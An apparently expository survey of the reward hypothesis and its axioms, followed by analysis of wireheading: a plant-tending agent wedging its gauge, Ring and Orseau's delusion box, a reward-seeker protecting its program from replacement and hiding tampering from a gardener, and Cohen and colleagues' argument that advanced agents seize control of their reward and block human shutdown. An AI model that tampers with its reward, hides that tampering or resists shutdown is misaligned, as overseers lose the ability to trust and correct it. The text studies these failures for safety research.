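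Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that any goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues determine the conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

A goal here is a preference relation between probability distributions over finite histories, defined without reference to any environment. One policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, the distribution of histories it has produced so far always ranks higher under the goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural interpretation but only one choice among several. Both the reward and the discount factor may depend on the latest observation and action, and a later reward is weighted by the product of all the factors before it. This covers ordinary geometric discounting, undiscounted totals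 (every factor is 1) and episodes that end (a factor of 0).

The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, where A, B and C are distributions over histories:

- Completeness: for any A and B, the goal prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
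- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

This continuity concerns mixtures of outcomes and is separate from the continuity of a utility function on endless histories. The four axioms hold if and only if the preferences rank all distributions over histories by the expected value of some utility function u. No further axioms are needed for history-dependent rewards, since each reward can be set to the change in utility.

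A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is needed for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Let x be one such pair, and let x·A stand for A with x added at the beginning. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = γ(x) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on A or B. Adding the same first step to two futures can shrink the difference between them, but it can never reverse their order. If γ(x) is 1 and two histories are equally likely, the agent does not care which of them x delays.

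The five axioms hold if and only if there is a reward function r with

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x) u(h).

This formula follows from the axioms. If the empty history has a utility of 0 and r(x) is the utility of the one-step history x, taking B to be the empty history turns the fifth axiom into the formula. The reward function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number.

Letting the discount depend on the observation slightly extends the range of goals. A sum of rewards can then express "see a 1 at least once" if a 1 has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0, while a 0 has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. The history 00 has utility 0, and the other three have utility 1. Fixed weights could not do this, since the two sides of the separability equation would be 2 and 1. "Exactly once" still fails, because the agent should prefer to see a 1 after a 0 but a 0 after a 1, and only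 a negative discount factor could reverse its preference this way.

### Objections to the axioms

Completeness conflicts with the view that some values are incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on this view and gives happiness and justice as possible examples. Incomparability differs from indifference, because a slight improvement to one option would settle the choice for someone who is indifferent but might not for someone who cannot compare the options. An agent has to act in either case, so its behaviour does not reveal the difference. But a designer who writes a reward function has to decide how much happiness is worth a given amount of justice, even if the designer's values don't determine the answer.

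Few people object to transitivity as a standard for goals. Psychologists have found that human choices often violate the theory's requirements, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

The classic objection to independence is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. One defence of these people is that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain $1 million. Utility functions on histories can allow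 for that, because the history includes the refusal. This defence does not apply to someone who cares about the spread of outcomes itself.

Goals with constraints violate independence too. Suppose a taxi should arrive as early as possible, while its expected energy use stays within 2 units.

| Option | Timeliness | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow trip | 1 | 2 |
| Fast trip | 3 | 3 |
| No trip | 0 | 1 |
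| Coin toss: slow trip or no trip | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss: fast trip or no trip | 1.5 | 2 |

The slow trip is better than the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. If a coin toss may cancel the trip, both plans respect the limit, and the plan with the fast trip is better. Once the toss lets the trip go ahead, the slow trip is better again, so the agent abandons its plan after a result it had allowed for, much as an agent with hyperbolic discounting does. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can conflict with independence in this way, and they find the resulting inconsistency harder to defend than a violation of independence alone. A defender of the constraint can answer that the limit applies to the whole plan as judged at the start, but then the agent has to keep track of branches that never happened.

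Continuity rules out strict priorities. Suppose avoiding accidents always comes first and arriving early only breaks ties. A slow, safe trip then ranks between a fast, safe trip and an accident. Continuity requires some mixture of the fast trip and the accident to be as good as the slow trip. But any mixture with a chance of an accident is worse than the slow trip, and the fast trip alone is better, so no such mixture exists. Hausner dropped the axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several components. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for strict priorities in sequential decisions. Abel and Ho list such goals as more expressive than Markov rewards but unsuited to dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values that makes Markov rewards convenient.

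A large penalty can imitate a strict priority. If arriving early is worth at most 1 and an accident carries a penalty of 1,000,000, the agent accepts at most one extra accident in a million trips. In a known environment with finitely many policies, a large enough penalty produces the same choice as a strict priority. No finite penalty works in every environment, because the difference in risk between two policies can be arbitrarily small. Small differences in risk are also a problem for strict priorities, because almost every action changes the risk of an accident a little, so the second goal would hardly ever influence a choice. An agent that seems to have strict priorities probably ignores very small risks, so its priorities are not fully strict.

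The fifth axiom excludes goals for which the past matters. The objection is that such goals can be coherent, as with doing something exactly once. The usual answer is to add the relevant part of the past to the observation or the state. Abel and Ho describe recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that does this for goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Goals that penalise risk may conflict with more than one axiom. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It wants a high average total and low variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives an average of 1 and no variance. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. Bowling and colleagues attribute the conflict to the fifth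 axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. That would make the best policy expressible, but a variance penalty also violates independence, which adding memory does not fix. For example, with a penalty of 1 per unit of variance, a certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1. If each option instead has a half chance of giving 0, the first has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, for a score of 0, while the second has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.25, so the preference reverses.

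*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five-axiom theorem but questions its scope. It distinguishes open-ended evolution, as a kind of goal-directed behaviour, from the pursuit of an objective. A bacterium's goals within its lifetime, such as keeping its acidity stable, serve a terminal goal across generations. If that is right, the reward hypothesis can be correct for agents with objectives and still leave out part of what people call purpose.

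### Results for agents that observe the state

The word "Markov" can describe an environment or a reward. Bowling and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the latest step, but they let the environment depend on the entire history. Pitis works with environments whose state the agent observes, as do Abel and colleagues.

| Work | What the goal ranks | Does the agent observe the state? | Form of utility or reward |
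|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Policies, each from a given state | Yes | Reward and discount depend on state and action |
| Abel and colleagues | Policies or fixed-length sequences | Yes | Reward from the latest step, fixed discount |
| Bowling and colleagues | Distributions over finite histories | No | Reward and discount depend on the latest observation and action |
| Wyeth and Hutter | Complete histories | No | Any continuous utility function |

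Pitis starts with preferences over pairs, each consisting of a state and a policy to follow from it, and assumes that these preferences do not depend on how the agent reached the state. The goal of applying fertiliser exactly once violates this assumption if the state shows only the latest dose. Pitis repairs such cases by treating two histories as the same state only if they end in the same original state and the ranking of all future policies is the same after both. For the fertiliser, the new state also records whether a dose has already arrived. In general, the number of new states can be infinite even if the number of original states is finite.

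His first four axioms again lead to expected utility. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that differ only in situations it will never reach. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans the same way just before and just after an action, which excludes the hyperbolic agents of the previous section by assumption. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires the utility of following a policy and then switching to another to approach the utility of never switching as the switch comes later and later. This excludes long-run averages, because any finite number of early steps can leave such an average unchanged.

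These axioms do not imply a fixed discount factor. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down a level but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and those four routes give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal happens for every fixed γ below 1, although the original utilities satisfy all seven axioms.

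In Pitis's result, the discount factor can exceed 1 for some states and actions, provided that the future is discounted in the long run. Earlier work by Meyer and Epstein limited it to at most 1 by requiring every conceivable sequence of states and actions to have bounded utility. A step with a factor above 1, repeated forever, would break that requirement. Pitis answers that some sequences are impossible, and a chess program, for example, does not need to evaluate the same opening move repeated forever.

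A fixed discount can still produce the right behaviour. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that make the best policy and its value come out correctly. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let U*(s′) be the best utility available from the next state s′. The reward is then

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of U*(s′)).

The ranking of suboptimal policies can still be wrong, as in the cliff example. This matters in practice because an agent that never finds the best policy has to choose among the others.

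Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task and show that each includes some that no Markov reward can express: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of fixed length. For instance, in a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the policies that always move in the same direction better than all others. A smaller example resembles the fertiliser problem. The agent passes through two states, has two actions, and should take a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action twice is also optimal.

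Part of this difficulty comes from requiring all acceptable policies to have equal value. A looser standard requires only that they be better than every unacceptable policy. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to take action 2 in both states. Giving action 2 a lower reward meets the looser standard, though the three acceptable policies are not equally good. Abel and colleagues compared the two standards on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Markov rewards could express more of the sets under the looser standard, but in nearly every setting there were some they could not express. Sets whose policies differed more from each other were harder to express.

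Some of their counterexamples are less convincing. In one, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and the task accepts just one of them. Pitis's fifth axiom rules out such a preference, and so does Bowling and colleagues' definition of a better policy, because both policies produce the same histories.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for a known finite environment, finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. The algorithm can handle several environments at once, but even if a task can be expressed in each one separately, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know exactly which environment Bob will face before she can choose his rewards.

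## What follows when reward depends only on observations

A designer who has found rewards that express a task must still deliver them through the agent's observations, because the utility U = Σ w(t) r(o_t) depends on nothing else in the world. An agent can therefore raise U by doing the task or by changing what it observes.

### Two worlds with the same value

Suppose that, after any history and action, each observation has the same probability in environment ν as in environment μ. In ν, the gauge measures real soil. In μ, the garden is dust, and a hidden computer simulates how a garden would respond to the agent's actions and sets the gauge to match. Because reward depends only on observations, every policy has the same value in both environments.

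The proof follows from the definitions. The probability of a finite history under a policy π depends only on π and on the environment's observation probabilities, so every finite history is equally likely in ν and μ. The expected reward at step t is an average over histories of length t, so it is the same too. Adding up the steps gives

V^π in ν = Σ_t w(t) E_ν[r(o_t)] = Σ_t w(t) E_μ[r(o_t)] = V^π in μ.

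We can take the expectation term by term because the rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum. Every policy has the same value in both environments, so the best policies are also the same.

An agent that is certain of μ from the start makes the same choices as it would if it were certain of ν, because its calculation doesn't include the real soil. The equality therefore doesn't come from the agent's ignorance. It also holds when rewards depend on the whole history. The proof uses only the probabilities of histories, so it applies to every utility function that takes a history as its input and has an expected value.

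Computing reward from single observations also loses other information. Suppose the agent also has a camera, so each observation consists of a gauge reading and a picture, and r(o) is still the gauge reading. A picture of a dead plant may improve the agent's forecasts, but it cannot lower the agent's utility. The agent's own record of having wedged the gauge cannot lower it either, although a per-step utility u(h) could take that record into account.

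### The price of a wedge

Whether the agent wedges the gauge depends on the numbers. Suppose that watering keeps the soil moist, but the gauge is slightly unreliable and reads 1 only 90% of the time. Wedging takes one step, during which the gauge reads 0, and from then on it reads 1 for ever. With the normalised geometric weights (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), the two policies are worth

- watering: 0.9
- wedging: (1 − γ)(0 + γ + γ² + …) = γ

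The agent therefore wedges the gauge when γ is above 0.9. It cannot do better by combining the two policies, because watering for k steps and then wedging is worth 0.9(1 − γ^k) + γ^k × γ, which lies between 0.9 and γ.

With γ = 0.95, the agent gains 0.05 by wedging, and the person who wanted a healthy plant loses it. If watering always gave a reading of 1, it would be worth 1, which is more than γ, and the agent would never touch the wedge, even with the same goal. The wedge is attractive because the gauge is unreliable, even though the error lies in the instrument and the soil is moist throughout.

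A more patient agent will also spend more steps on wedging. If wedging takes n steps, it is worth γ^n, so the agent would spend up to 10 steps on it with γ = 0.99 and up to 105 with γ = 0.999.

Under quadratic weights the wedge comes late. Wedging at step t is worth

0.9(1 − 1/t) + 1/(t+1),

which reaches its maximum of about 0.903 at steps 18 and 19. The best plan is to water for at least 17 steps and then wedge. Someone who watched those 17 steps would see a reliable gardener. The agent learns nothing new at step 18 and does not change its mind, since the wedge was part of its plan from the start. Its effective horizon has simply grown long enough to justify the lost step.

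Wedging the gauge is a simple case of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains that the name refers to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes tampering with a measurement from exploiting a badly specified reward. An agent that waters only the few centimetres of soil around the gauge is exploiting a badly specified reward, because it leaves the measurement intact but the reading is a poor measure of the plant's health. A designer could correct this by specifying the reward better, for instance with more gauges, whereas tampering calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal. The two are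 equivalent for the agent, because both produce a reading of 1.

The wedge changes only the input to the reward function r, not the function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats tampering with the function as a separate problem.

An agent has much more to gain from tampering when it also removes the upper limit on reward. In one AIXIjs demonstration, Aslanides puts an agent in a grid with a special tile. If the agent visits the tile, it can modify its sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number the software handles safely, about 10^16. That is far more than the agent could earn without tampering, and Aslanides calls taking this reward rational "almost by definition". With rewards capped at 1, tampering can add at most the difference between 1 and the average reward without tampering. That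 difference was 0.1 for the unreliable gauge and would be 0 for a perfect one.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a general version of the wedge. Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment and a box that stands between it and the agent. At step t, the agent's action has two parts: an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a program d_t, which goes to the box. The inner environment produces an observation e_t, and the agent receives

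o_t = d_t(e_t).

The box starts with a program that passes everything on unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, including one that outputs the same observation whatever the inner environment produces. The inner environment cannot read the program.

Four agents face the box. They have the same beliefs, written ρ, but each has its own per-step utility and weights. In the table, ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with the history h.

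| Agent | Per-step utility u(h) | Future steps that count | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation | a moving window, all steps equally | yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | all, each half as much as the one before | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | a moving window, all steps equally | yes |
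| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the step a fixed distance ahead | no |

The argument about the reward-seeking agent compares a lower limit with an upper limit. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. If the agent programs the box to give a reward of 1, it expects at least P on average, since it gets 1 whenever the box exists and at worst 0 otherwise. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most P r̄ + (1 − P), since no reward exceeds 1. Using the box is certainly better when

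P > P r̄ + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 2/3 when the average honest reward is 0.5 and about 0.91 when it is 0.9. When the average is 1, the threshold is also 1, which no probability can exceed.

The threshold is sufficient but not necessary. It covers the worst case, in which an environment without a box gives 0 to an agent that tries to use one and 1 to an agent that does not. If the attempt is harmless when there is no box, any positive P is enough, provided that r̄ is below 1.

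A harder assumption to grant is that the box is free. Programming it takes no time and does not interfere with the ordinary action, whereas wedging the gauge cost a step. Suppose that the agent has geometric weights and needs n steps at reward 0 to set up the box. The lower limit falls from P to P γ^n, and the condition becomes

P > 1/(γ^n + 1 − r̄).

If γ^n is 0.8 and the average honest reward is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.77. If the honest average is 0.9, the threshold is above 1, so even an agent certain that the box exists has no reason to use it, for the same reason that an impatient agent does not wedge the gauge.

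The agent must also come to believe that the box works. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make P sufficiently high for the argument. Hibbard likewise writes that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. But a reward-maximising agent explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward, and AIXI can stop exploring too early. An agent that gets high rewards without the box and starts with a low P might never find out what the box can do.

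Hibbard remarks that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau make a similar reservation and present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments". For an agent that already knows it has a free box, the conclusion requires only the inequality 1 > r̄. As Hibbard also points out, it does not depend on AIXI's particular prior. The main uncertainty is whether an agent will reach that situation.

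### Forged goals, easy predictions and hard ones

The goal-seeking agent counts its goal as reached when its observations show it, so a forged sequence of observations is as good as a real one. Suppose the shortest sequence that meets the goal has k steps, doing the real task takes l steps, and forging succeeds with probability P. Each extra step halves the utility, so forging is worth at least P × 2^(−k) and doing the real task is worth 2^(−l). The agent therefore forges if P exceeds 2^(k−l). If a forgery takes 2 steps and the real task takes 5, a probability just above 1/8 is enough. If the real task also takes 2 steps, the threshold is 1, which P cannot exceed, so this argument does not show that the agent would forge.

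The prediction-seeking agent is drawn to the box because programming it to print zeros forever would let the agent predict every observation. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will learn about the box before it learns to predict the inner environment. Each prediction error rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so an environment with a prior probability of 2^(−k) takes about k errors to learn. All the environments with a box are together more probable than the one true environment, so the agent needs fewer errors to conclude that there is some box than to identify the true environment.

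This argument is weaker than the one about reward. The halving rule gives the largest number of errors the agent can make, and comparing two maximums doesn't show which fact the agent will learn first. The box can also prevent only finitely many errors, because in a deterministic, computable world the agent makes only finitely many before it predicts everything correctly. A reward-seeking agent with an unreliable gauge, by contrast, gains from the box at every step.

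The two agents also lose sight of the world, because they have to replace their observations with their own inventions. A reward-seeking agent can overwrite only the reward in each observation, so it still sees the world clearly. Ring and Orseau consider the two agents' self-blinding closer to human drug use than the reward-seeker's behaviour is.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants its history to have been as improbable as possible in advance, because an improbable history rules out many environments. The box runs a deterministic program, which can rearrange or discard information about the world but cannot add any. For example, suppose there are sixteen equally likely environments and eight of them have a box. Once the agent knows there is a box, ρ(h) is 1/2. If it then has the box print zeros, all eight environments predict the same zeros, and ρ(h) stays at 1/2. If it instead looks at the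 inner environment, and each observation rules out half of the remaining candidates, three observations bring ρ(h) down to 1/16. Its per-step utility then rises from −1/2 to −1/16.

Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent, which knows the true environment, will not use the delusion box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The agent might still use the box occasionally, or permanently use a program that only swaps the symbols 0 and 1, since the swap loses no information. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence.

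That conclusion is doubtful if the agent is meant to get anything done. The agent may learn more by letting the plant die than by keeping it alive. It could also spend its time tossing a fair coin and count the results as knowledge, because each toss rules out half of the remaining deterministic programs. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a way to avoid self-delusion that works for agents with many different purposes.

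### Why a reward-seeker tries to survive

Once an agent has wedged its gauge or programmed its box, the only thing it can still lose is its own program. Ring and Orseau examine this by placing the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it, while an infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever program is there. They compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

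The two agents behave identically in a special case where the program can be only the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box print a reward of 0. The original can overwrite its reward and still receive all the other information, including what the true reward would have been. It sets the reward to 1 while it runs, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is running and 0 otherwise. Since both agents also have the same weights, the reward-seeking agent's expected sum is the weighted sum of its probabilities of being intact at each step.

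The reward-seeking agent now cares about the world again, but only because events there can endanger it. It has a reason to water the plant if the gardener replaces any agent whose plant dies, but if the gardener inspects the gauge instead, the agent has a reason to hide the tampering or keep the gardener out.

The threat of replacement can also be enough to keep the agent honest. Suppose that it has geometric weights with γ = 0.99, and that honest work is safe and pays 0.9 on average. Using the box pays 1, but at each step there is a probability δ that someone notices and ends all further reward. Its value is then

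(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 1%, this is about 0.50, so honest work is much better. The box is better only when δ is below about 0.11%. Whether the agent tampers therefore depends on how well it can avoid being caught and how much reward tampering yields.

The equivalence with a survival agent depends on the simpleton, which turns the reward off. If the agent instead jammed the gauge with a wedge that stayed in place after another program took over, the readings of 1 would continue. The agent counts those future readings when it plans, whichever program is acting, so it would protect the wedge rather than its own program. If replacement means that no more observations arrive, as with death in Martin and colleagues' theory, survival matters again because the missing rewards count as 0. The equivalence therefore holds in general only if losing the program also means losing the reward,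 although Ring and Orseau think that their special case has a more general meaning.

Survival is a more awkward goal for agents that must blind themselves, because staying safe requires information about the world that the box hides. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Fear of modification can also make an agent incurious. In one of their environments, one action deletes the survival agent's program for one step and then restores it. The agent eventually stops taking that action for good, so it would not notice if the action had become harmless. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs its program, but only as a means, because keeping the program intact does not by itself bring in new knowledge.

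### Does reward come from the world or from the sensor?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already knows about the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), try to show why a capable agent would find out. Cohen explains their six premises one at a time in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* outlines the argument more briefly.

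In a thought experiment by Cohen and his coauthors, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number the camera records as its reward. Two hypotheses explain all of the agent's past rewards. Under what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while under the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. For the plant-tending agent, reward comes from moist soil under the distal model and from the position of the needle under the proximal model.

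These hypotheses agree only about what has happened so far, whereas the real and simulated gardens agreed about every possible course of action. The agent can therefore test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper because the agent's reward comes from the camera. This refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number shown to the camera.

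The argument requires an agent that forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. A system trained on a narrow task may do very well without such hypotheses, because training has already built in the right responses. Cohen grants this, but replies that difficult and economically valuable work requires an agent to learn what earns reward as it goes along, as a person does in the first few minutes of an unfamiliar video game. His reply is plausible for a general-purpose agent, but it limits the argument to agents that keep learning from reward while they work.

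Such an agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty and recognise the value of information. The value recursion does this automatically, as the example of the blocked pipe showed, so AIXI meets the premise by definition, but other agents need not. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a counterexample, an agent that considers a range of plausible world-models and judges each plan by the model least favourable to it. For wedging the gauge, that is the model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, because wedging it would not satisfy them. The agent therefore never runs the test, provided it is pessimistic enough to keep considering both models. Cohen claims only that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would not produce an agent like this unless somebody set out to build it.

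The agent must also start without a strong bias towards the distal model. Cohen gives chess as a counterexample. "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and rewards me when it registers a win", so a chess program would hardly consider tampering with the computer. But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its work already models most of what the proximal hypothesis needs, so the hypothesis adds little complexity. The hosts ask whether designers could teach the difference by covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen answers that the proximal model needs only a small amendment to fit this training, namely that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "invalid" button. He leaves open whether many such complications could make the proximal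 model too unlikely to consider.

The cost of a test has to be small as well, which Cohen thinks very likely because a brilliant agent can usually invent a cheap one. The gauge example shows how cost, patience and prior belief combine. Let q be the probability that the wedge works, and suppose that the agent can find out in a single step at reward 0 and return to watering if it fails. Trying it is worth

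γ[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.9] = γ(0.9 + 0.1q),

compared with 0.9 for watering. With γ = 0.99, the test is worthwhile if q is above about 9%. With γ = 0.999, 0.9% is enough, and with γ = 0.9 no probability is. Suppose next that the proximal model needs a program 20 bits longer than the distal one. In a prior like AIXI's, it then starts with about a millionth of the weight. Testing it pays only if the agent's time scale, 1/(1 − γ), is above about nine million steps. So a bias towards the intended hypothesis protects the designers only from agents that are not too patient.

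Cohen acknowledges that a short-sighted agent is therefore the main exception to this premise, provided it also can't extend its own deadline. An agent that cares only about the next hour might still try to break the clock if it could do so within an hour and a half. The test may also be dangerous, because people who notice an agent covering its camera may switch it off, and an agent that expects this will count it as a drawback.

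If these four premises hold, the agent maximises the sensor reading. One of the two further premises that make this dangerous to people is that the agent can act freely enough to have some way of gaining lasting control over its reward, which for Cohen means taking over the world. The hosts object that it would be much easier for the agent to alter its own memory so that the reward always reads as 1. Cohen replies that this alone would be a poor plan, because people would notice and shut the agent down, so it would also have to prevent them from interfering. A sealed room might make this impossible. Cohen proposes that the operator stay in the room with the agent, which would communicate only in text and care only about reward received before the operator leaves.

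U does not limit how far the agent goes to secure its reward. Raising the probability of maximum reward from 1 − 10^(−6) to 1 − 10^(−7) adds less than a millionth to its utility, but the agent still pursues that gain because energy, effort and harm to others do not appear in the sum. The Conversation describes the result as a contest for every joule of usable energy, in which the agent builds a fortress around its camera to protect it from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. The agent must also be patient to plan this far ahead. With γ = 0.99 per step, it has almost no reason to prepare for an asteroid due in ten thousand steps, because rewards from then on carry only about 10^(−44) of the total weight.

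The last premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent beats less capable opponents whenever winning is possible. This is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced", so the open question is whether anyone will build such an agent. The hosts object that large, capable groups have tried and failed to take over the world, and that several AI systems might hold each other in check. Cohen doubts that they would, because if the others also want reward, the most capable system can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. He thinks that setting two agents directly against each other would be unstable, because the first to gain an advantage would win. His reply is strong against overseers that satisfy the first four premises themselves, but weaker against short-sighted or pessimistic ones, since he exempts such agents.

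The argument is conditional, and Cohen identifies most of the ways to avoid its conclusion. It shows that even a perfect measurement of what people want does not remove the problem if the agent can interfere with how that measurement becomes its reward.

### Reward as a goal and as a training signal

All of this concerns agents defined as maximisers of U, but Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems trained with reward need not be such agents. He considers methods that use reward to adjust a neural network directly so that it takes rewarded actions more often. The network need not represent reward at all. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may acquire habits and aims that concern rubbish. If it later learns that a button controls its reward, it has no obvious motive to press the button, and it may avoid doing so because the reward would change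 it to care less about rubbish. This objection does not challenge the definition, since Turner agrees that AIXI explicitly maximises reward and would wirehead, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI. Cohen replies in Hear This Idea that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar tasks must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and can then interfere with that observation, whatever it is called.

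Recent evidence does not settle the matter. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classifies the closest earlier experiments as reward hacking, such as game-playing agents finding bugs that inflate their scores. A system can learn such tricks without having reward as its goal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents whose rewards were tied to internal needs. The trained agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although an ideal maximiser of the same reward would have solved it at every setting checked. The definition alone was therefore a poor guide to what these agents did. The training had not made them care about the task either, which counts against the simple hope that agents will come to value whatever their designers meant to reward.

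## Utility functions that refer to the world

An agent that maximises a sum of rewards has no reason to prefer moist soil to a wedged gauge, because the soil does not appear in its utility function. A world-based utility function assigns a number to what happens in the world, whether or not the agent observes it, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number. For the plant-tending agent, let m_t be the wetness of the soil at step t, from 0 for dry to 1 for moist. The new utility is

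W = Σ_t w(t) m_t,

with the same weights as before. The agent cannot read m_t from its latest observation, so it has to estimate it.

This changes the choice between watering and wedging. As before, the gauge reads 1 only 90% of the time in moist soil, and wedging it costs one step. Suppose also that the soil is moist at every step when the agent waters it and dry at every other step. With normalised geometric weights, the policies have these values:

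| Policy | Sum of rewards | Weighted wetness |
|---|---|---|
| Water at every step | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wedge, then do nothing | γ | 0 |
| Wedge, then water | γ | γ |

If γ is above 0.9, the reward-maximising agent wedges the gauge and is then indifferent to whether it waters. The agent with the new utility waters at every step, however patient it is. If it wedged the gauge, it would see the same endless run of 1s, but its history would also contain the wedging and the lack of watering, so it would know that the readings are not evidence about the soil.

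### From histories to hidden states

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function U of the whole history, including the actions. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | history so far, a) U(h),

where h runs over the complete histories that could follow. U can be an estimate of how wet the soil was, but nothing in the formula requires this. If U is the sum of rewards, the result is the old agent. The designer therefore has to write a function that says, for every possible history, how wet the soil probably was.

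Hibbard divides this task into two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment, choosing the model q that best explains the history h once its prior probability is taken into account. It then averages the utility over the hidden states that the model allows:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

Here z is a possible sequence of hidden states, and u_q is a utility function that can refer to them. If the model gives moist soil a probability of 0.8, the per-step utility is 0.8. The agent has no model at the start, so Hibbard gives it a temporary utility function that makes it explore, and switches to the model-based one after a training period.

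One of his examples includes a simple version of the delusion box. A hidden variable, which we can picture as a switch, is reset at random every four steps. The agent can observe the switch or replace what it sees with an observation of its own choosing. At each step it guesses the switch's next position and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. An agent that watches the switch is certain to get three of every four guesses right and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. Its average would fall to 0.5 if it always replaced its observations, so it keeps watching.

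The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Hibbard draws. The agent needs only one look after each random draw, so it could replace its other three observations without losing utility. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic environment an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations. Testing the soil also doesn't change the agent's estimate of its moisture on average. If the agent thinks the soil is moist with probability 0.7, a perfect test will raise its estimate to 1 with probability 0.7 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.3. The test is useful only if the agent would act differently after a bad result. World-based utility thus removes the reward for tampering with a sensor, but it gives the agent a reason to protect the sensor only when the readings could improve its choices.

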